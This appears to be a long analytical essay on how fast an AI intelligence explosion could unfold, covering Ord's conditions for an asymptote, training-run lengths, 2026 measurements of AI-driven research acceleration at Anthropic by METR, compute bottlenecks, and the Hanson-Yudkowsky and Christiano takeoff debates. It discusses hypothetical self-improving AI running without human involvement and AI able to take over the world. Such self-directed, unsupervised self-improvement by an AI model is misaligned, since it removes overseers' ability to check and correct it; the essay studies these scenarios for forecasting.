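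Ord proves that if the rounds get shorter, A reaches an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about endless series of steps. Second, the gains must add up without limit, because otherwise even infinitely many rounds would leave A below some fixed value.

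Ord illustrates this with two unusual loops. In one, the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on. The total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. The other loop does have an asymptote, even though its round times shrink only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

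The two examples show that an asymptote has little to do with danger. If A starts at 1 in the loop without an asymptote, it grows to a 620-digit number in four rounds. In the loop with an asymptote, A needs more than 12,000 rounds to rise by 10. A loop without an asymptote could therefore carry a system far past human ability in a day, if its rounds were short and its gains large. Ord makes a similar point with a milder case. If AI made research ten times as fast and caused no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's progress every year.

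Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an asymptote unless one assumes the shape of the curve beforehand. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Under the standard equation, this pattern implies that p is above 1 and that an asymptote lies ahead. But if growth kept gaining ten percentage points a month, A would have a finite value on every future date. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

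He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they reach a floor, a loop that gains a fixed percentage per round will settle into exponential growth, much faster than the exponential growth that human researchers produced. Between these two phases, growth would accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the rounds. Eventually growth would level off as the system ran out of room to improve.

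### Four years and a day

A simple example in which the rounds do shrink fast enough comes from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). As Ord retells it, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AIs take over the engineering behind the doublings. The first doubling after that still takes two years. But the AIs run on the computers they are improving, so they now think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on, so the speed of the computers becomes infinite four years after the AIs take over.

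In this example, the time left until the asymptote always equals the length of the doubling that has just finished:

| Doublings completed | Time left before the asymptote | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 16 times |
| 6 | 23 days | 64 times |
| 8 | 5.7 days | 256 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 1,024 times |

On paper, the last day contains an infinite amount of growth. But it comes after almost four years in which anyone with access to the figures could have watched the doubling time fall from two years to about a day and a half. When the last day begins, the computers are already a thousand times as fast as when the AIs took over.

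Someone who believes in a one-day takeoff could reply that takeoff should be measured from when the AIs reach human level, which might happen only on the last day of the four years. That would satisfy Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff. But AIs below human level would then have been doing all the world's chip engineering for years, and it is hard to see how nobody would have seen the takeoff coming.

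The example also favors a sudden finish because it assumes that ideas never get harder to find, so that β is 0 and p is 2. If β were 0.5, still with no crowding, each doubling would take about 71 percent as long as the last, and the whole process would last almost seven years. The computers would already be several million times as fast as at the start when the last day began, because weaker acceleration leaves less of the growth for the end.

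Suppose now that no doubling can take less than a week, because engineers have to make and install something each time. This doesn't affect the first seven doublings, the last of which takes about eleven days. The eighth would have taken less than six days but now takes seven, as does every doubling after it. From then on, the computers get about 10 percent faster each day.

This pace would still make the computers more than four quadrillion times as fast in a year, but it is far slower than a takeoff in a day. With the floor, the computers need almost four months to become a further 100,000 times as fast, which they could have done in less than twelve days without it. The floor is the only difference between the two cases, and each round achieves the same amount in both.

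### What would have to happen in 24 hours?

Nobody knows how large an improvement separates human-level AI from superintelligence. A 100,000-fold gain will do as an illustration, since it is a round number of about the size in Urban's story. If the whole gain has to fit into a day, the length of a round dictates how much each round must achieve:

| Length of a round | Rounds in 24 hours | Gain needed in each round |
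|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 0.8 percent |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 8.3 percent |
| 1 hour | 24 | 62 percent |
| 6 hours | 4 | 18-fold |
| 24 hours | 1 | 100,000-fold |

The last row describes a single jump rather than a loop, so it needs a different kind of argument, such as Byrnes's argument about a missing algorithm. The loops in the other rows require a steady supply of improvements, each ready as soon as the previous one is in place.

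Researchers often measure AI progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 62 percent takes about two and a half months, so growing 62 percent an hour would mean making that much progress every hour. Around half of the recent growth came from new chips and higher spending, but nobody can make and install many new chips in a day, so software would have to supply all of the gain.

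Very short rounds need a gain of only 0.8 percent each, but gains that small can be hard to detect. A system that doesn't check whether a change helped will sometimes build on one that made things worse. If a change made the software run faster, the system could measure that almost at once. But if it raised the success rate on some test from 50 to 50.4 percent, the system would need roughly a quarter of a million attempts with each version to be reasonably sure of the improvement.

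### How long do real rounds take?

AI developers can improve their systems in several ways, and a round of improvement takes far longer in some than in others. The slowest rounds require better hardware. Ord estimates that inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that building a new chip factory takes years. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but they might need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.

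Software is quicker to change. Davidson and colleagues estimate that pretraining, the first phase in which a leading language model learns from huge amounts of data, takes about three months. Post-training, which then sharpens particular skills and shapes the model's behaviour, may take weeks, though researchers could make and test some small changes within a day. The fastest loop changes only the scaffold, which an AI can rewrite in seconds. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, splits up its tasks and feeds results back to it.

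At least with today's kind of AI, a takeoff within a day would have to rely on the fastest loops. Ord expects these to run out of improvements soon, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If an agent keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same, it will probably find some useful changes and then stop finding more. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has, but can only help so much if the model doesn't understand the problem.

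Changes to post-training have sometimes brought large gains. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that selected enhancements improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute would. Four to eight improvements of that size could produce a 100,000-fold gain in a day if their effects multiplied and somebody could find them all in that time. Neither condition is likely. The gains came on particular kinds of task, several enhancements may exploit the same weakness, and developers will have used the obvious ones long before a system reaches human level. Still, nobody has shown how many remain, and finding them is probably the most plausible route to a one-day takeoff through many quick rounds of self-improvement.

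Davidson and colleagues also conclude that, in principle, effective compute might eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. One reason they give is that researchers could test some post-training changes within a day. The other is that fruit flies can already double their number of small brains roughly once a day, since a pair can turn into about two hundred adults in eight days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run any program, and that better enhancements might allow doublings in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a 100,000-fold gain would take 17 days.

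They call a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense "very unlikely" because computing power is limited and training takes three months. They also note that a takeoff lasts months in one well-known model even with very aggressive settings. This is strong evidence about AI built with current methods, but much weaker evidence about AI that could learn without a long training run.

People can also limit how fast the loop runs. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) takes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that a job can't take less time than the part that isn't sped up, and applies it to people who work with AI. If people spend a tenth of a three-month round deciding what to do next and checking the results, the round will still take nine days even if the AI's part takes no time. Liang's model leaves out AI that pursues its own goals without human direction. A takeoff in a day would need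 a loop with no people in it, or people who approve each step within minutes.

### Can training runs get shorter?

Eth and Davidson reply that training need not take three months. Developers choose how long to train a model by weighing the cost of computing power against the value of finishing early. If progress were very fast, they would want to finish much earlier, and better algorithms would let them. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or they could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for capability.

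If each training run takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, the total time is finite, and Ord's Zeno condition holds. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months, infinitely many runs would take 20 months if each takes 90 percent as long as the last, or eight months if each takes 75 percent as long. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they acknowledge that shortening the runs might use up so much of the efficiency gain that progress stops accelerating.

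This argument rebuts the claim that long training runs make acceleration impossible, but it gives much less support to the idea of a takeoff within a day. In the eight-month case, all the remaining runs fit into one day only once a single run takes about six hours. By then, developers have completed some twenty runs and almost all of the eight months have passed. Solomonoff's example follows the same pattern over years instead of months. Eth and Davidson also don't suggest that real training runs could keep shrinking forever.

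Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research comes out of a 100-day training run. In one typical setting, software reaches its asymptote after 5 months if every new idea improves the AI immediately, and after 16 months if the AI also needs retraining. In the most extreme setting, it takes 1.3 months without retraining and 4.6 months with it. Starting from a 30-day run shortens the 4.6 months to 3.2. The calculation assumes that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

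So even the most extreme setting, with no retraining, gives more than a month. But Davidson does not model improvements to post-training or to how efficiently a finished model runs, and he thinks these could conceivably allow a very fast takeoff without any training from scratch.

When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their own model, their results changed by no more than two percentage points. This differs from the finding in Davidson's note because the two analyses rest on different assumptions. Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs get shorter in step with progress, so they are already short when progress becomes very fast. In Davidson's note, AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes months. This counts against the idea of a takeoff out of nowhere, because the more abruptly AI takes over research, the more the long training runs slow progress.

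Davidson and Houlden think AI progress, averaged over a year, could become more than ten times as fast as it has been, but not thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. A 100,000-fold gain in effective compute is about five years of progress at the recent rate. Making that gain in a day would require progress about 1,800 times as fast.

### How high could the climb go?

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might also stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. Writers often assume it would stop only at those limits, and then reason about the result as if it were all-knowing. Long before a system met the limits on data and prediction that Benthall and Sotala describe, it might reach the limit of what silicon chips can do, or of what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power. It might lack data about skills that people never put into words. The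 first AI in the series might have a defect that it could not work around, or become so complicated that further changes did as much harm as good.

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become before reaching its limits. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years. If so, AI could become about ten thousand times as efficient just by learning as well as we do, though they allow for anything from a hundred to a million times. They then guess how much better than a human brain an AI could learn, given that it could study only relevant material, from excellent teachers, for far longer than a human lifetime, and share what it learned directly with its copies. In total, they estimate that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude,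 and they describe much of this as guesswork.

A 100,000-fold gain is five orders of magnitude, so it would fit under even the lowest of these ceilings. But in Davidson and Houlden's model, the ceiling affects progress long before a system reaches it. r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Once r drops below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. They concede that this decline in r is a very specific assumption and could be wrong in either direction. If r started at 1.5 and the ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, the slowdown would begin a third of the way up, after a gain of about 5,000-fold.

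## How strongly does AI now speed up AI research?

Most models of an intelligence explosion start from the point when AI does all of the research. In 2026 people and AI were still doing it together, and observers disagreed about what that meant. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others think researchers have just got a better tool, as accountants did when spreadsheets replaced paper.

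A spreadsheet makes accountants faster, but it doesn't help anyone design a much better spreadsheet. Showing that AI is different takes more than a long list of tasks it can do. AI also has to speed up AI research, and the faster research has to produce systems that speed it up again.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing figures on how much AI speeds up AI research in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where humans play none. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level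 prompt while a person supervises.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent. No part of the work reached level 5, at which Claude could find a problem, solve it, test the solution and put it into use without a person.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic based these numbers on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July work records, including Slack messages. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

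Claude was therefore grading Claude, possibly too leniently. A constant bias alone would not explain such a steep rise, but the cut-off between levels might explain part of it. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of them up to level 4 at once.

The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed-up it brings. If the tasks Claude leads used to fill 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go only about 35 percent faster, because people would still have to do the other 74 percent.

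### More code, but how much more research?

AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Staff also produced much more code. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise if they produced eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under one standard economic model. In every model METR tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output.

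This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, which seems generous. When writing code takes almost no effort, people also write code they would not have bothered with before.

Asking people directly is not much better. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, up from about half that with a previous model a few months earlier.

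Even if we knew exactly how much AI raises staff productivity, we could not infer from that alone how fast AI is improving, because research also needs computing power and some experiments take a long time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how uncertain the link between productivity and progress is. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large, or around 40-fold. The Redwood author was very sceptical of this estimate and guessed that making the researchers' work five times as fast would be enough.

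### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

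METR tracked progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

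The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain this difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

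METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though nobody can rerun the year without AI to check. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it attributes the acceleration in late 2025 partly to things other than AI.

A doubling can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. One good research idea may have been enough to cause that doubling. If the doubling since October 2025 also came mostly from ideas like this, it would not show that a loop had started.

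Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make checking harder, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions. METR is also more credible because its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

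Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The Indian Express also reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates don't show whether each model helped build the next. Even if it did, the generation time, or the length of one pass around the loop, would have been at least weeks.

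In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

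### What researchers expected to be hard

A year before METR's assessment, most researchers in one study already expected AI to take over coding before the rest of their work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself.

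Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

Most of the researchers at AI companies saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One researcher with experience inside a company attributed the confidence there to how many past objections had turned out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Academics were under pressure too, because those who talk about intelligence explosions risk looking like crackpots.

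These numbers don't measure how common each view is among AI researchers, because Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improvement and through personal contacts. The reasons participants gave are more useful. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad.

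Chan and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can make such judgments. In some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In an early test, an automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Such workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the conference itself.

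AI also still fails at some of the more routine work. OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

None of this shows that AI can find a fundamentally new approach. One interviewee, a PhD student, doubted that the language models of 2025 could, partly because people often can't tell beforehand which ideas will prove groundbreaking. A loop of many small improvements might not need a groundbreaking idea, but a single large jump would, because the missing algorithm that Byrnes describes would be a far bigger discovery than anything in a workshop paper.

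### What could happen after full automation?

Chan and 21 colleagues made the most prominent recent projection of what would follow if AI did all of the research. The group includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, of AI research and development within a few years.

OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of millions of automated researchers. They can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that lasted up to eight hours. If that corresponds to a researcher's working day, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people that leading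 companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

So much labour would make progress accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, but progress would fade if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues took their figures for r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who had studied the history of three subfields of AI research. The three central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, so progress would speed up at any of them. But the 90 percent credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

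The projection itself takes a few lines of arithmetic:

- Averaged over the three subfields, λ, which describes how output rises with the number of researchers, is 1.40. β, which describes how much harder ideas become to find, is 1.01.
- The difference, 0.39, means that each doubling of software efficiency makes the growth rate 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
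- A tenfold higher growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how fast software alone has been improving. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

About a year and a half after full automation, AI would therefore improve ten times as fast as today, making a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. Chan and colleagues end the calculation there. If the calculation continues, the equation reaches its asymptote less than two months later, which is a reason to doubt the equation at that stage rather than to expect that outcome.

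The value of λ looks too high. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would get more than two and a half times as much done, yet Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With that value and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. But the calculation starts from today's rate of progress, so it leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions. That gain could make the process much shorter.

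Chan and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about r. Existing estimates are based on how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished models run, and r may differ between the two. Computing power also grew quickly during the years Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the progress they credited to better software may have been possible only because of that growth, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

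Other errors would make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the first phase of training, and they treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though any number of mediocre researchers might still not replace a genius. The historical measure of labour is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, not on doublings within weeks.

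Chan and colleagues discuss several things besides diminishing returns that could slow the loop. Data could run short, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. Models can make their own data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is unclear how far this method extends to other fields. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has established which ones or how much they would hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues also found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

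### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Computing power is the limit analyzed in the most detail. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed roughly the same, so it matters whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a number from economics called the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is the percentage by which a company will increase its computing power per researcher if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. When σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and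 extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do without more computing power.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to be above 1, the usual condition. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

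They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

But the largest models also grew, and researchers may need experiments nearly as large as those models to find out what works. Whitfill and Wu ran a second analysis in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Chips got cheaper, but each experiment needed so many more of them that its price rose faster than wages. This analysis estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero more researchers would add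 nothing without more experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, which especially weakens the second version. The first version has somewhat better data, but allowing for the size of the largest models changed its answer completely, which should not have happened if it were correct.

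Even if σ is below 1, the limit could take effect early or late. Assume that labour and computing power start out equally important. If σ is 0.5, an infinite number of researchers with the same chips could only double the total research effort. If σ is 0.9, they could multiply it by up to 512. A takeoff could hardly begin if research effort could only double, but it could do a great deal of damage before reaching a 512-fold limit.

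Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on computing power is mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. But researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, and better research might make such predictions more reliable. Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to settle the question.

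### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research considerably without setting off a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, which would require AI to keep accelerating progress even if companies added no more people or chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from a July 2026 economic analysis by Tom Cunningham and others that the productivity gains had not yet reached this threshold, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

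The technologist and writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In September 2026, he estimated that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. His estimate is compatible with everything METR measured. Anthropic was still adding computing power and people were still directing the research, so a doubled pace does not show what AI could have done without either.

However, a gap of that size could close quickly. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the strength of the loop doubled as fast, a fivefold gap would close in about seven months and a tenfold gap in about ten. But the loop might strengthen more slowly than task length grows, because AI may become able to do much longer tasks while other parts of the work still cause delays, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

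People who expect the gap to close soon rely mostly on trends. In May, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the September paper, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or higher. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) defines this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and Clark says he reached the conclusion reluctantly. After METR's report, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both forecasts concern when AI might start improving itself without people. Even if that happens in 2027, it could still take years to produce a superintelligence.

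### What timescale does the evidence support?

Some of this evidence is about how long it will be until AI can do the research alone, and some is about how fast progress will be before or after that point.

| Evidence | Timescale it supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | AI took over the lead on a quarter of the work within about six months |
| METR's assessment | Two years of earlier progress in one year |
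| Epoch AI's index | Progress almost twice as fast from April 2024 |
| thezvi's extrapolation | The loop might close in less than a year |
| Clark | Research without people by the end of 2028, more likely than not |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation |
| Whitfill and Wu | No dates; acceleration is possible in one analysis and implausible in the other |
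| Naam | No self-sustaining loop as of September 2026 |
| Field and colleagues' interviews | No agreement on how long an explosion would take |

None of these figures supports a takeoff within a day. Even at double the earlier pace, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute would take about two and a half years. Achieving it in a day would require a pace about 1,800 times the earlier one, and METR's highest plausible figure for the speed-up was 3 times.

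Like Solomonoff's example, the equation that Chan and colleagues use has a last day before its asymptote. With their numbers, that day would begin almost nineteen months after full automation. By then, software would be roughly ten million times as efficient as at the start, already above the lowest ceiling that Davidson and Houlden consider possible.

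## Would weaker systems come first and give warning?

In the smooth models, the fast final day comes after months or years when anyone with the figures could have seen progress speed up. Many researchers expect the same of any real takeoff. They argue that before someone builds an AI that can improve itself enormously, someone will have built one that is slightly worse at improving itself, and that weaker system will already have changed the world. If they are right, even a new kind of algorithm would first appear in weaker versions, and people would have time to notice them.

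### Thousands of small insights

Hanson made the economist's version of this objection in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagines an investor reading the business plan of UberTool, a fictional company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool plans to improve them in private, selling almost nothing until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

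The nearest real case Hanson knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users, he argues, so a project that works alone has to find them all itself.

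Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent.

Yudkowsky replied that no earlier invention had redesigned the inventor. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. He argued that Hanson's historical growth figures all come from a world in which natural selection, and later the human brain, did the inventing and hardly changed, so nobody can extend them to an AI that rewrites itself. Hanson answered that this was Yudkowsky's own untested theory and that it fitted history badly. Under that theory, for example, writing was one of the great accelerators, but few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming.

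Events since then have supported each of them on a different point. A single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems, which counts against Hanson's view of intelligence as many separate skills. But no project has left all the others behind, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept overtaking one another. Hanson had expected competitors to stay close, partly because information would leak between them.

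### A month before a day

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, put the objection in terms of growth in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Yudkowsky annotated the essay passage by passage, then argued about it with Christiano in a long online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano assumed that people would want useful AI and spend heavily to get it, so they would adopt anything that made it more useful as soon as it worked at all. Usefulness would then rise in small steps. At some point, AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole. Doubling the speed again might take six months, and the doubling after that three. AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He estimated that at the crossover, AI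 would take about a year to become twice as useful, rather than weeks.

He applied the same reasoning to a takeoff in a day. If a system could take off in a day, another system could have done it in a month years earlier, and would have taken off first. A financial argument supports this. If training an AI that could take over the world is worth a certain sum, training one that could only transform it was almost certainly worth half as much six months earlier, because the owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

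The argument depends on people using each system as soon as it becomes capable enough. Christiano said a hard takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started to. A long ban on automated AI research could have this effect if it ended suddenly. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

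### How early is "earlier"?

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but he says they don't have to come much earlier or have effects that anyone notices. He gives the example of a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a reaction, which existed an hour before the one that could.

The pile shows how a small difference in design can make a huge difference in output. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds, but if each produces 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's ability to improve itself could cross a similar threshold with little change in its design.

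But the physicists in Chicago had plenty of warning. They measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and worked out beforehand which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. The pile's power output would have given them no warning, because it was negligible until the end. Naam's estimate that the AI research loop was still 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself is a far cruder attempt at the same kind of measurement.

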